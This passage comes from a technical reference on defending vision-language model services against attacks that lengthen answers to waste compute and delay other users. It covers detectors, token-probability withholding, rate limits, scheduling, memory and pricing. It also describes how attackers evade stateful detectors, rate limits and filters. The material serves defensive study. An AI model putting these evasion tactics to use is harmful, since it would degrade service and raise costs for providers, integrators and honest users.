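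Answer length may help distinguish video from an attack, because similar frames should usually produce descriptions of similar length. But descriptions can also grow without an attack, for example when a camera pans from an empty street to a busy one. A product that handles video would need its own threshold, or an exemption for registered cameras.

### Storage, privacy and shared accounts

Detection requires fairly little storage. Li and colleagues reported that the fingerprints of a million images take up about 2 gigabytes, and their system compared a new image with 100,000 stored ones in a few milliseconds. Chen and colleagues calculated that one user sending 1,800 images a minute for 100 hours would generate 10.8 million records of 256 numbers each, or 5.5 gigabytes in total.

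A provider eventually has to clear its old records, so an attacker can wait until it does and then continue. Li and colleagues simulated attackers who paused after each rejection until Blacklight's daily reset. On CIFAR-10, the fastest attack needed 1,092 resets, or about three years, and made little more than one query a day. If Blacklight detected ChronoPatch equally well, 794 queries would take about two years, and the 312 queries for the smallest Qwen3-VL model would take about ten months.

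Keeping records also creates a privacy risk. Fingerprints are safer than copies of the images, but they can still reveal that two people uploaded the same picture. Deleting the fingerprints daily and changing the secret value in the hashes limits how long the provider can link those uploads, but it also leaves less history for detecting an attacker who searches slowly.

Integrators complicate the choice of whose images to compare. All of an integrator's customers may reach the provider through a single account, so closing that account to stop one attacker would cut off the other customers. The integrator can tell its customers apart and block only the suspicious one, but it sees only the traffic to its own product, and an attacker can spread a search across several products that use the same model. The provider could detect that search by comparing images across accounts, and could then reject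 individual queries without closing any account.

### Attacks with no search to detect

In a transfer attack, or an attack built on downloaded open weights, the attacker searches for a working image without querying the target. Chen and colleagues say their detector can't find either kind of attack.

They proposed combining it with adversarial training on images built for several other models. In their test on CIFAR-10, this cut the success rate of one transfer attack from 73.8 to 14.4 per cent, but raised the classifier's error rate on clean images from 7.8 to 14.6 per cent. A provider would need to find out whether a VLM could gain similar protection with a smaller loss of quality.

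An attacker can also test images that don't resemble each other until one works. When Ni and colleagues transferred inputs to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, nearly one in five lengthened the answer by more than 20%, so an attacker would need about five uploads on average to find one that worked.

Chen and colleagues recognised the same gap for classifiers. Their detector protects against an attacker who wants to alter a particular picture, but an attacker who wanted any mistake would find one after about 13 tries, because their classifier got 8 per cent of ordinary images wrong. Efficiency attackers can often use any picture too, since the provider's costs rise whatever it shows. In *ChronoPatch*, even a random search reached the output cap for 63.3 per cent of images on Qwen3-VL. That test kept the same underlying picture throughout each search, but random search doesn't build on earlier results,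 so an attacker could try each patch on a different photograph. Whether this would take many more queries is unknown.

### Withholding token probabilities

A provider can also make the search harder by returning less information. VLMInferSlow uses token probabilities to measure how likely the model is to end its answer and how uncertain it is about each word. Wang and colleagues tested the attack without these two signals on Flamingo, using MS-COCO images. Guided only by answer length, it lengthened answers by 63.74 per cent, compared with 128.47 per cent with all three signals, and increased latency by 43.52 per cent, compared with 105.56 per cent.

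Withholding probabilities therefore halved the effect on length in that test, but length was also the most useful single signal. The two measures based on probabilities together achieved only 35.25 per cent. Hiding the official token count would achieve little, because an attacker can still count the words in the answer, and it would make bills harder for integrators to check.

ChronoPatch needs no probabilities, even on commercial services. *ChronoPatch* reports that VLMInferSlow, which had access to them, lengthened Qwen3-VL's answers by 20.89 per cent, far less than ChronoPatch did. But the comparison again confined both attacks to the same small part of the image, which suits ChronoPatch better. When Wang and colleagues let VLMInferSlow change the whole image, it lengthened LLaVA-1.5's answers by 78.56 per cent, more than the 45.21 per cent ChronoPatch achieved on that model. The settings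 differ, but probabilities may still help an attacker who makes faint changes across the whole image.

Some customers use token probabilities to judge how confident a model is, and they would lose that ability if a provider removed them all. A provider could instead return only the probability of each token the model selected, which would hide most of the information about uncertainty. It should also leave out the probability of the final EOS token. VLMInferSlow gives each position in the answer ten times as much weight as the one before it, so it gets most of its information about when the answer will end from that probability.

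## Can the serving system limit the damage when an attack gets through?

The serving system can contain an attack that gets past the filters and monitors, even without recognising it. It receives requests and assigns them to GPUs, so it determines how much of the hardware one user can occupy and who has to wait.

### How one long answer delays other people

Ni and colleagues tested JPPO, their attack on the image and prompt together, on a server running four copies of a model, each on its own GPU. The GPUs shared a single queue, and each took the next request when it finished its last. Requests arrived at random, and honest users alone kept the GPUs busy 80 per cent of the time.

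When an attacked request occupies one GPU, the other three receive enough work for 3.2 GPUs, so the queue grows until the attacked request finishes. With BLIP-2, normal requests arrive at about 7.6 a second, and three GPUs can finish about 7.1 a second. An attacked request takes 19.58 seconds, and by the time it finishes, about nine extra requests are waiting. The last of them waits about 1.3 seconds for an answer that takes 0.42 seconds to generate. With Qwen2.5-VL, normal answers take 4.61 seconds and attacked ones take 24.03, so only about one extra request builds up.

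Random arrivals make the delays worse, especially when two attacked requests overlap. Ni and colleagues measured the time within which 95 per cent of honest requests finished under the largest attack the four GPUs could sustain without overload. On MS COCO images, it rose to 1.94 times its normal length with Qwen2.5-VL and 55.9 times with BLIP-2. Users of a fast model suffer more because a 20-second blockage is much longer than their requests normally take.

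### When the queue stops keeping up

Let r be the fraction of the server's capacity that honest requests use, k the factor by which the attack multiplies latency, and a the attack's share of all requests. For every honest request there are a/(1 − a) attacked ones, and each of those needs k times as much work. The total load is therefore:

load = r + r × k × a/(1 − a)

At a load of 1, work arrives as fast as the GPUs can do it. Above 1, the queue keeps growing for as long as the attack continues. Setting the load to 1 gives the attack share at which the server becomes overloaded:

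a/(1 − a) = (1 − r)/(r × k)

On MS COCO, k is 24.03/4.61 = 5.2 for Qwen2.5-VL and 19.58/0.42 = 46.6 for BLIP-2. With r = 0.8, the server becomes overloaded when attacks make up about 4.6 per cent of requests to Qwen2.5-VL, or about 0.5 per cent of requests to BLIP-2.

Ni and colleagues place the start of overload at an attack share between 4 and 5 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and between 0.50 and 0.75 per cent for BLIP-2. These ranges agree with the load formula but do not independently confirm it, because Ni and colleagues used the same formula to classify each attack share as stable or overloaded. Their later runs provide a slightly better check. For Qwen2.5-VL at an attack share of 5 per cent, the load calculated from the service times in those runs was 1.04, and the formula predicts 1.02. For BLIP-2 at 0.75 per cent, the load was 1.10, and the formula predicts 1.08.

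The threshold depends heavily on how busy the server already is:

| Capacity used by honest requests | Attack share that overloads Qwen2.5-VL | Attack share that overloads BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 2.1% |
| 80% | 4.6% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 2.1% | 0.2% |

Spare capacity is therefore a defence. Doubling the number of GPUs on a server that is 80 per cent busy raises the threshold to about 22 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL and 3 per cent for BLIP-2. But the provider has to pay for the extra hardware. If it adds GPUs automatically as load rises, an attack increases its bill instead of lengthening the queue.

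An operator can also reduce k by capping the output length. With a cap of 128 tokens, an attacked BLIP-2 request took 4.29 seconds instead of 19.58, which raises the threshold from 0.5 to 2.4 per cent. A timeout has a similar effect. Qwen2.5-VL's clean latency on MS COCO averaged 4.61 seconds per image, with a standard deviation of 0.43. A ten-second timeout would rarely affect such clean requests and would raise the threshold to about 10 per cent.

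The timeout should count only the time a request spends running. If it also counts time in the queue, legitimate requests will fail before they start when the server is busy, and users who retry will add to the load. The server must also stop generating when the timeout expires, or the GPU will keep working on an answer that nobody receives. Ni and colleagues did not test timeouts.

### Limiting the number of requests

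Ni and colleagues tested a limit on how often each identity, such as an account or an access key, could send requests. Each identity's allowance refilled at five requests a minute and could hold at most two unused requests. Honest identities sent at most one request a minute, well below the limit.

A single identity sent all the attacked requests. On MS COCO, it averaged 2.19 a minute with Qwen2.5-VL and 3.45 with BLIP-2, both below the limit, so the system rejected its requests only when several arrived close together. Across both models and datasets, the system admitted 82.74 to 91.34 per cent of attacked requests. It would have admitted them all if the attacker had spaced them evenly.

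The arrival rates imply that this one identity shared the server with about 42 honest identities on Qwen2.5-VL and 458 on BLIP-2. Without a limit, it took up 23.5 per cent of the GPU time used on Qwen2.5-VL and 27.2 per cent on BLIP-2. The table shows how the controls affected honest users' delay on MS COCO, relative to the same server without an attack.

| Model and control | Attacked requests admitted | Load | 95th-percentile latency |
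|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, no control | 100% | 1.04 | 42.9 times normal |
| Qwen2.5-VL, request limit | 91.34% | 1.01 | 13.1 times normal |
| Qwen2.5-VL, request limit and safety filter | 90.15% | 1.00 | 14.5 times normal |
| BLIP-2, no control | 100% | 1.10 | 108.6 times normal |
| BLIP-2, request limit | 82.74% | 1.04 | 80.7 times normal |
| BLIP-2, request limit and safety filter | 82.57% | 1.03 | 86.4 times normal |

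The request limit helped Qwen2.5-VL more than BLIP-2, even though it rejected a smaller share of the attack, because Qwen2.5-VL's load was already close to 1. BLIP-2 still had a load of 1.04 after the limit took effect. At that load, an hour of traffic brings 62.4 minutes of work, so the wait grows by about 2.4 minutes every hour. At a load of 1.01, it grows by only 36 seconds an hour.

These latency figures depend on how long the test lasted. Each run measured 5,000 requests, which would take about 1.9 hours to arrive on Qwen2.5-VL and 11 minutes on BLIP-2. While the load stays above 1, a longer attack produces longer delays. The limit slowed the queue's growth, reducing delays from 42.9 to 13.1 times normal, but they wouldn't necessarily settle at that level.

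The content-safety filter, WildGuard, made little difference because it rejects very few JPPO prompts. The latency multiples rose slightly, although a little less work reached the VLM. WildGuard ran on a separate GPU, but the measured latency included the time it took to check each prompt.

### Counting compute instead of requests

Four GPUs that are 80 per cent busy have 0.8 of a GPU to spare, or 48 seconds of GPU time every minute. A JPPO request to Qwen2.5-VL uses 24.03 seconds, so two a minute take up all the spare capacity. A limit of five requests a minute still lets one identity ask for up to 120 seconds of GPU time.

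With the request limit, an attacker needs only one identity to overload the server on either Qwen2.5-VL or BLIP-2. If the provider instead limited GPU time, it could give each identity five times what an honest user needs for one request a minute. On Qwen2.5-VL, that would be about 23 seconds a minute, and an attacker would need three identities to overload the server. On BLIP-2, it would be 2.1 seconds, and an attacker would need 23 identities.

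Tokens are a practical substitute for GPU time, since the server already must count them. An output token should count for much more than an input token because it uses far more GPU time. The count should include visual tokens and the hidden special tokens that Hidden Tail exploits.

The number of tokens an answer will need isn't known when the request arrives. The server can deduct the full output cap from the user's allowance in advance and return the unused tokens afterwards, but this may prevent an honest user from sending several short requests at once. Alternatively, it can deduct tokens as the model generates them and let the balance go below zero. The user then has to wait for the allowance to recover, but one long answer has already exceeded it.

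### Sharing capacity fairly

A fixed limit can turn users away even when GPUs are idle. Fair scheduling instead decides whose request runs next when users compete for capacity. The best-known method for language models is the Virtual Token Counter, which Sheng, Cao and colleagues presented in *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024).

The scheduler keeps a running total of the tokens processed for each user, weighting output tokens more heavily than input tokens. When there is room for another request, it chooses one from the waiting user with the lowest total. When a user returns after a quiet period, it raises their total towards those of the active users, so nobody can build up priority while idle and then flood the server. The scheduler doesn't need to predict an answer's length, because it updates the total as the model generates each token.

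The Qwen2.5-VL server in Ni and colleagues' test has four GPUs, which provide 240 seconds of GPU time a minute. An equal split among 42 honest identities and one attacker would give each about 5.6 seconds. Honest users need only about 4.6 seconds each, so a scheduler that divided GPU time fairly would meet all their needs and leave about 48 seconds for the attacker. The attacker could run two JPPO requests a minute, and any others would wait without adding to anyone else's queue.

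The fair scheduler does not interrupt an answer in progress, so on a server that runs one request per GPU, an attacked request would still block a GPU for 24 seconds. An attacker with 50 accounts would get 50 shares unless the provider could link the accounts, for example through a payment method. Sheng and colleagues designed the scheduler for text models, so a provider of VLMs would also have to account for the compute needed to encode images.

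Integrators need their own scheduler. If all of a shop's customers reach the provider through one account, the provider's scheduler protects other companies from the shop, but not the shop's customers from each other. The shop would have to count tokens per customer and manage its own queue.

### Does the queue test overstate the harm?

Ni and colleagues turned off continuous batching, a standard feature of modern serving software. With it on, a GPU works on many answers together, generating one token for each at every step. When an answer ends, a waiting request can take its slot immediately, so a long answer occupies one slot while shorter answers finish and are replaced in the others.

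Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind VLMInferSlow, measured how well the serving system protects other users in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. They used the open-source serving program vLLM to run Qwen3-8B, a text model, with 16 slots on one GPU. Even when 50 to 75 per cent of requests came from a strong looping attack called LoopLLM, other users waited only 3 to 5.7 per cent longer for their first token. Each later token took about 7 per cent longer, because the GPU had to read a larger cache at every step.

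The researchers also derive a limit on the extra wait for the first token. On average, one attacked request adds at most its own prefill time divided by the number of slots, however long its answer becomes. With a prefill time of 100 milliseconds and 16 slots, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds. It holds only if the server has enough memory and is less than about 94 per cent busy.

Continuous batching therefore shortens delays, but the overload formula still applies. If honest requests fill 80 per cent of the slots and an attack makes answers last 5.2 times as long, the server will be full once attacks make up 4.6 per cent of requests. Batching raises this threshold by letting the server handle more traffic. If it tripled throughput, the same honest traffic would use 27 per cent of capacity, and the threshold would rise to about 35 per cent on Qwen2.5-VL and 6 per cent on BLIP-2.

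Ni and colleagues' test therefore probably overstates the harm that a given number of attacked requests would do to a modern server. But if a provider used the higher throughput to run fewer GPUs, those GPUs could be 80 per cent busy again, with the same threshold as before. Neither study tested an attacked image on a server with continuous batching, so the effect on other users of a production VLM is still uncertain.

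### When memory runs out

Requests share GPU memory as well as slots, and their growing KV caches can fill it. When that happens, vLLM interrupts a recently started request to free space. Current versions discard that request's cache and recompute it later. vLLM also admits requests in order, so if the next one doesn't fit, smaller requests behind it have to wait too.

This weakens the protection that batching provides. In the main experiments by Wang and colleagues, LoopLLM caused 1,104 interruptions on Qwen3-8B and raised the average wait for a first token from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds. The slowest 1 per cent of requests waited at least about 58 seconds. ExtendAttack raised the average wait on Gemma3-12B from 0.13 to 10.55 seconds. These results show that existing attacks can cause serious delays when memory is short, although the paper describes them as largely ineffective against modern serving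 systems.

The researchers then built an attack to keep memory nearly full. Using ordinary text prompts, it raised the average wait to 11.05 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 97.83 seconds on Gemma3-12B. The attack cost about 40 per cent less at busy times, when honest users had already filled part of the memory.

Other serving software can be more vulnerable than vLLM. SGLang, another open-source program, reserves memory for tokens that running requests may still generate, so it can stop admitting new requests sooner. Under LoopLLM, the average wait with SGLang was 12.65 seconds on Qwen3-8B and 267.30 seconds on Gemma3-12B, compared with 1.80 and 3.46 seconds with vLLM. The tests used different numbers of attack requests, but on Gemma3-12B the wait was far longer with SGLang even though it received fewer of them.

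Limits on length make it harder to fill the memory. Wang and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with the input and answer limited to 8,192 tokens in total, and none of the attacks increased the average wait for a first token. This model also tended to end its answers sooner than the others. A cap of 512 output tokens, as in Ni and colleagues' main tests, would restrict the growth of each request's cache much more tightly.

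Visual tokens take up part of a VLM's cache before the answer begins, so a request with a short answer can still use a lot of memory. A provider or an integrator should therefore also limit the number and dimensions of images in each request.

However, size limits don't stop the model from writing a long answer about a small image. Ni and colleagues' attack on Qwen2.5-VL worked with images of 224 by 224 pixels.

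### Protecting the shared memory

A provider could also limit how much cache memory each customer's running requests occupy. Wang and colleagues argue that such a quota would prevent one customer from filling the memory if it covered all the accounts that customer controlled. Limits on each account's request rate or number of simultaneous requests would be weaker, because an attacker could spread the load across several accounts.

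The scheduler could let a small request go ahead when the one in front doesn't fit. This would keep short requests moving, but an honest user's large request might wait much longer, and an attacker could fill the remaining space with small requests. Fair scheduling would also reduce the blocking, but if too strict, it could starve honest users who need long inputs. Neither change would free the memory that running answers already hold or fully remove the resulting slowdown.

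When memory runs out, the server could interrupt the request using the most memory instead of the most recent one. This would often stop the attacker's request, but it would also penalise someone analysing a long document, whose large cache would take more work to recompute than a small one.

These scheduler changes are proposals without test results. Wang and colleagues did test extra capacity, and found that under an attack of fixed strength, spreading the model over four GPUs instead of two greatly reduced delays, and using eight neutralised the attack. An attacker could respond by sending more requests.

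They also suggest tracking each user's ratio of output to input tokens and slowing down users whose requests consistently produce very long answers. The ratio would be less informative for a VLM, because a single image can add a thousand input tokens and make a 500-token answer look short. A provider could instead compare each user's output with normal answers to similar images and prompts. A user who sent only a few attacked requests might still go unnoticed.

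### Reusing answers to repeated images

An attacker who has used nearly an hour of GPU time to build a JPPO input will probably want to reuse it. If the provider caches the answer to the first request, it can return that answer for exact copies with almost no computation. Ni and colleagues calculated that, to prevent overload, the cache would have to answer 35 to 50 per cent of attacked requests on Qwen2.5-VL and 65 to 85 per cent on BLIP-2.

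The share of attacked requests that the cache has to answer depends on how fast they arrive. It is half if they arrive at twice the rate the server can handle, and three-quarters if they arrive at four times the rate the server can handle.

An exact-match cache is a low-overhead defence against repeated inputs, but an attacker can avoid it by changing one pixel or one word. Matching similar images would catch more copies, but it could give honest users the wrong answer, since two invoices may look nearly identical and show different totals.

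### Pricing and spending limits

Metered pricing discourages attackers who use their own accounts, but they pay only for tokens, not for the delay they cause other users. In Wang and colleagues' main tests on vLLM, the memory-filling attack cost between $0.42 and $0.95 per run, assuming prices of $0.50 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. Someone who wanted to disrupt a competitor's service could easily afford that.

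Under a flat rate, the provider bears the cost of the extra computation. Ni and colleagues calculated that 1,000 JPPO requests with MS COCO images used an extra 6.60 hours of GPU time on Qwen2.5-VL and 4.92 on BLIP-2. These figures assume that each GPU runs one request at a time, so batching should lower them. A provider can keep a fixed price and still limit its loss if the price covers a set number of tokens rather than requests.

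Metering moves the loss to an integrator that pays by the token but lets its own customers upload images for free. In the test with greedy decoding, JPPO added about 430 tokens to each of Qwen2.5-VL's answers. At $1.50 per million output tokens, 1,000 such requests would cost the integrator an extra 64 cents. That loss is small but grows with the number of requests, the output cap and the price of the model.

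A single company-wide spending limit caps the integrator's bill, but all customers lose the service when the money runs out, so an attacker can use the limit to shut the product down. A smaller budget for each customer, with an alert when one customer's spending rises unusually fast, would contain the loss better. For visitors without accounts, the integrator would have to tie the budget to something else, such as a network address, which an attacker can change more easily than an account.

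The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, uses the term "denial of wallet" for an attack that runs up a victim's pay-per-use bill. Its 2025 list of risks for applications built on language models covers this under "unbounded consumption". The recommended controls include rate limits, user quotas, timeouts and monitoring of resource use. The 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also lists energy-latency attacks as a threat to availability.

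These controls are useful even without an attacker. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* describes how the launch of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 brought heavy traffic, and its developers had underestimated how much computation its long reasoning would need. The combination used up the available capacity and disrupted the service.

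## Why is there so little research on defences in the black-box setting?

Researchers developed most of the defences described so far for other purposes, such as protecting image classifiers, shortening the answers of text models or running busy servers. In their 2025 paper VLMInferSlow, Wang and colleagues named their "limited exploration of defense strategies" as a weakness and asked for more robust defences, especially in the black-box setting. Two surveys from 2026 indicate how much progress the field has made since then.

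### What the surveys found

*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, from March 2026, describes purpose-built defences against runaway generation, such as repetitive loops, as "largely absent" for multimodal models. The survey lists a few multimodal methods for answers that stay on topic but run too long, including certainty-based routing and ways to trim the model's context, but these aim to save computation in ordinary use.

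*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, from September 2026, covers a wider field that includes object detectors and vehicle software. It calls defences "nascent" and sorts them by type of evidence in a table of about two dozen entries. Only two of the methods in the table concern VLMs. One purifies a VLM's input with a diffusion model, and its developers tested it against attacks that cause wrong answers, not long ones. The other, BlindSight, skips part of the attention computation, which reduces a VLM's arithmetic operations by 32 to 41 per cent. It is a general efficiency method and does not limit the length of an answer.

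The surveys show that dedicated defences are rare, but they may have missed some. For example, the September table lists JPEG compression and similar filters only for other kinds of system, and leaves out the tests on VLMs by Wang and colleagues and by Ni and colleagues.

### What the attack papers tested

Much of the direct evidence on defences for VLMs comes from papers that introduce attacks. The table below covers three papers from 2025 and 2026, each of which attacks at least some models without using their weights.

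| Paper | Defences tried | Kinds of defence | Attack adapted to the defence? | Model internals needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (VLMInferSlow) | 1 | Image transformation | No adaptation described | No |
| Ni and colleagues (JPPO) | 12, plus a calculation for caching | Eight image transformations, prompt sanitisation, early stopping, request limit, safety filter | No adaptation described | No, but early stopping needs control of decoding |
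| *ChronoPatch* | 6 | Four image transformations, repetition penalty, early stopping | Not for the penalty or early stopping, which faced fixed attack images; no adaptation described for the rest | No, but the penalty and early stopping need control of decoding |

The 19 tests cover about ten kinds of defence, because some defences appear in more than one paper and Ni and colleagues tried some filters at several strengths. None of these defences needs the model's weights, gradients or hidden states. An integrator could apply the image filters, the request limit and the safety filter without the provider's help. Black-box defences in the second sense, which work without access to the model, have therefore had some testing.

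The field lacks a defence designed for this problem. *ChronoPatch* cites work published between 2016 and 2019 for its four image filters, years before NICGSlowDown appeared in 2022. The cited work dealt with image classifiers, for which the length of an answer was not an issue.

The tests also provide little evidence on how well defences work in combination. Ni and colleagues paired their request limit with the safety filter and then with early stopping. *ChronoPatch* recommends combining image filters with controls on decoding, but reports the result of each defence separately.

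Evidence from another kind of system suggests that the lack of adapted attacks matters. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes an attack on a service in which a small model on a device passes difficult images to a larger model in the cloud. The attack makes the device pass on far more images than it should. Researchers tried twelve simple defences, including JPEG compression, median filtering and random resizing. Once they adapted the attack to these defences, it defeated all twelve, and the device again passed on at least 99.8 per cent of attacked images. The VLM tests used several of the same filters, so the modest protection measured there may shrink further against an attacker who expects them.

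### Are researchers rewarded for attacks?

One possible explanation is that researchers gain more from publishing an attack than a defence. Efficiency attacks on VLMs and captioning models have done well in peer review. NICGSlowDown appeared at a leading conference in computer vision (CVPR), Verbose Images and LingoLoop at one in machine learning (ICLR), and VLMInferSlow at one in language research (ACL). Hidden Tail appeared in an IEEE security journal. Reviewers accepted VLMInferSlow with a single defence test on one model.

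These publications show that an attack paper can succeed with very little work on defences. They don't show that reviewers undervalue defences, because that would require data on rejected defence papers. Researchers who study text models and object detectors face similar incentives, yet have produced purpose-built defences such as PD3F and Underload.

Efficiency attacks may also receive little attention. According to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, general surveys of adversarial attacks concentrate on wrong answers, and surveys of attacks on VLMs largely omit attacks that lengthen the output. Someone looking for a problem to work on would find far more about jailbreaks, which trick a model into breaking its safety rules. This has plausibly steered people away from efficiency attacks, but that is an inference.

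### Did defenders have anything to defend against?

Wang and colleagues wrote that all earlier efficiency attacks on VLMs assumed white-box access. They had no other black-box attack to compare with theirs, so they compared it with random noise, JPEG compression and images built on other models. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* lists one other black-box attack on VLMs from 2025, EO-VLM, and says that white-box methods still dominate the field.

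Before 2025, researchers who wanted to stop outsiders from searching for a working image had almost no published attack to test against. Research on classifiers gives a rough idea of how long defences take to follow an attack. Boundary Attack, which needs only a classifier's final decision, appeared in 2017, and Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed their stateful detector in 2019. A similar delay after VLMInferSlow would put the first stateful detectors for VLMs in about 2027. This is only one precedent, but it suggests that their absence in 2026 is not surprising.

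White-box attacks have existed since 2022, and a monitor that stops abnormal answers, or a model trained to end its answers on time, would be just as useful against them as against black-box attacks. The lack of other defences is therefore not explained by how recent black-box attacks are.

### Does work on shorter answers fill the gap?

Researchers have worked a lot on making models answer more briefly. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* finds that much of this work is designed to shorten the average answer in ordinary use, without accounting for an attacker.

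*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* gives examples from text models that reason before answering. Concise CoT instructs the model to reason briefly, which shortened responses by about 48 per cent with little loss of accuracy outside mathematics. CoT-Valve, which adjusts the model's weights, reduced the average reasoning length on a set of school mathematics problems from 741 tokens to 225, and accuracy fell by less than 0.2 per cent.

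Neither an instruction to be brief nor a change to the weights sets a maximum output length. The model may not follow the instruction, and an attacker who controls the prompt can remove or contradict it. Changing the weights makes short reasoning more likely but doesn't guarantee it for an input designed to prolong the answer.

A lower average can make an attack more effective relative to normal use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal answers fall from 200 tokens to 100 while attacked answers stay at 1,000. The amplification factor for length rises from 5 to 10. If the provider then removes half its GPUs because normal traffic needs only half the work, the remaining GPUs are as busy as before. A server that is 80 per cent busy would, by the overload formula given earlier, become overloaded when attacks made up 2.4 per cent of requests, instead of 4.8 per cent.

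Both surveys show that researchers focus on average efficiency. It is less certain that this focus has drawn them away from security, since people who work on efficiency might not otherwise have worked on attacks.

### What can outsiders measure?

Independent researchers cannot see how much energy a commercial service uses or how it schedules requests. Ni and colleagues could therefore report only answer length for the two external services they tested. *ChronoPatch* also reported the delay that a user sees, but measured energy only on open models.

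Researchers also limit their tests on external services for ethical reasons. Ni and colleagues sent few requests, never several at once, and did not try to strain the services. Such a test can't show whether a defence protects other users during a real attack.

These limits explain the lack of evidence from commercial services better than they explain the lack of defences. A researcher can download an open model and act as the provider, as Ni and colleagues did with five consumer GPUs.

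Researchers could test image compression as a defence on commercial services by measuring only the length of the answers. They could build images that lengthen a service's answers, compress them before uploading them again, and check whether the answers return to normal. This would be useful because integrators can apply this defence. In all three audited papers, the researchers tested defences on models they ran themselves.

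It is harder to judge whether secrecy among providers has held back research. Ni and colleagues treat timeouts, output caps and production scheduling as service-specific details and exclude them from their defence evaluation. If providers have effective controls that they don't publish, their services are better defended than the literature suggests. The answers from the services tested in *ChronoPatch* still became longer, despite any controls the providers had applied. But the experiment sent at most 500 queries to each service, too few to show how those providers respond to heavy, sustained use.

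### The lack of a shared benchmark

A benchmark would let researchers compare defences on the same models, images and attacks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* finds no standard description of what the attacker can do and no agreed measure of success. It contrasts this with research on attacks that cause wrong answers, which has long used a limit on the size of pixel changes as a common standard. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* also reports that evaluations differ too much to compare easily.

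The three audited papers illustrate the problem. Wang and colleagues limit the overall size of the change to an image, Ni and colleagues limit the change to each colour value, and *ChronoPatch* limits the area that the patches cover. The papers also measure length differently and use different decoding settings.

Quantisation is the only defence tested in all three papers, and no two of them tested it on the same model. It barely affected VLMInferSlow on Flamingo, but it removed more than a third of the increase in length that ChronoPatch caused on Qwen3-VL, as did each of the other three filters tested against that attack. These results don't show whether the difference came from the attack, the model or the strength of the quantisation.

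Without a shared set of attacked images, anyone who develops a defence also has to rebuild the attacks, which takes a lot of computing time. Based on figures from Ni and colleagues, building one JPPO input for each of their five models takes about 4.2 hours in total on a single GPU, and building one Verbose Images input for each takes about 5 hours. Building both inputs for all five models from 1,000 pictures would take about 380 days of GPU time. A public collection of finished inputs would remove most of this computation for a first test, but researchers would still have to build new inputs to test a defence against an attacker who knows how it works.

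Text models have at least one relevant benchmark, *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (Guo, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2025). Its subtitle describes it as "a black-box attack-side benchmark", so it appears to compare ways of causing long answers rather than preventing them. It also uses text prompts, so it could not test an image filter.

The lack of a benchmark makes defences harder to compare, but it cannot fully explain why attacks outnumber them, because attack researchers also published without a common benchmark.

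### Do people assume that output caps are enough?

An output cap already limits the cost of each answer, so operators and researchers may see little need for a more elaborate defence. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* gives some support for relying on enforced limits. A cap works without recognising attacks, so an attacker cannot get past it by disguising one. Detectors are less dependable. ReasoningBomb, an attack on text models that reason, evaded the three kinds of detector tested against it at least 98.4 per cent of the time.

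However, according to the survey, caps are an incomplete solution and have drawbacks. Operators often set them well above the usual output length. The survey cites a study in which 1,370 of 1,455 public translation models (94 per cent) had a limit of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. Wang and colleagues describe the same practice among VLM operators.

A cap this loose leaves much of the problem unsolved. The sources describe how operators set caps and what caps can do, but none shows that confidence in caps has discouraged research on other defences.

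### Perhaps the threat is modest

There may be few defences because the attacks usually do less harm than in the largest reported results. Inputs built on open models barely lengthened the typical answer from external services. Searching for effective inputs by querying a service directly can take hundreds or thousands of queries, and attackers on metered services pay for their own tokens. Ni and colleagues expect "localized" pressure on cost and availability, which depends on repeated requests to services that share hardware or don't fully charge for use.

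A slower answer is not necessarily a failure, either. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* gives a simple formula for an attack that slows one stage of a request:

overall slowdown = 1 + f × (A − 1)

Here f is the share of the normal time that the stage takes, and A is the factor by which the attack slows it. The request misses its deadline only if the overall slowdown exceeds the deadline divided by the normal time. In the invented example from the start of this reference, a request took 2.5 seconds, of which decoding took 2, so f is 0.8. If the user can wait ten seconds, the overall slowdown must exceed 4 for the request to miss its deadline, so the attack must make decoding take more than 4.75 times as long. Doubling the answer's length would add two seconds, and the request would still meet its deadline.

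*ChronoPatch* weakens part of this argument by showing, on commercial services, that an attacker who can query a service doesn't have to rely on transfer and that withholding token probabilities doesn't prevent the attack. The experiment compared clean and attacked requests in random order, with the same prompts and settings, so changes in the service's workload are less likely to have caused the difference between them.

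The evidence is still thin. The paper gives a single figure per service for each measure and doesn't show how much the results varied between images. On open models, the search starts with 100 candidate images. With that many candidates, 500 queries would allow only about five rounds for one picture. If 500 was the total number of queries for each service, the results may be based on very few pictures. They also don't measure the provider's energy use or costs, or delays for other users.

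The results also do not show that an attacker could easily overload such a service. If its servers were 80 per cent busy and the work per request grew in proportion to the answer's length, ordinary requests from an attacker would overload the servers once they made up 20 per cent of all traffic. With the increases measured in *ChronoPatch*, that share would fall to between 12 and 15 per cent. The attacker would still have to send a large part of the traffic, and a provider could treat this much like an ordinary flood of requests.

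A modest increase in demand can do more damage when a service is near capacity. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports that GateDrain, the attack on the system that passes images from a device to the cloud, raised demand on the cloud model by a factor of only 2.16. Near capacity, the time within which 99 per cent of legitimate requests finished rose by a factor of between 2.26 and 12.8, depending on how the requests arrived.

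The threat is also greater for organisations that host open-weight models themselves, because an attacker with the same weights can achieve much larger increases than those measured on commercial services. In the queue tests by Ni and colleagues, a small share of such requests overloaded a busy server. These organisations have the most to gain from a tested defence, and they control the whole system, so they could use one that needs access to the model's internals.

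## What must a robust defence satisfy, and how should it be tested?

An operator choosing a defence needs to know how much compute an attacker can still waste and how much the defence worsens service for honest users. Few published tests measure both. A robust defence should limit the compute one user can consume, leave answers to honest users largely unchanged, and cover every kind of excessive answer. It should also save more compute than it uses, work with the access its operator has to the model, and withstand attackers who know about it.

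### A limit on what one user can cost

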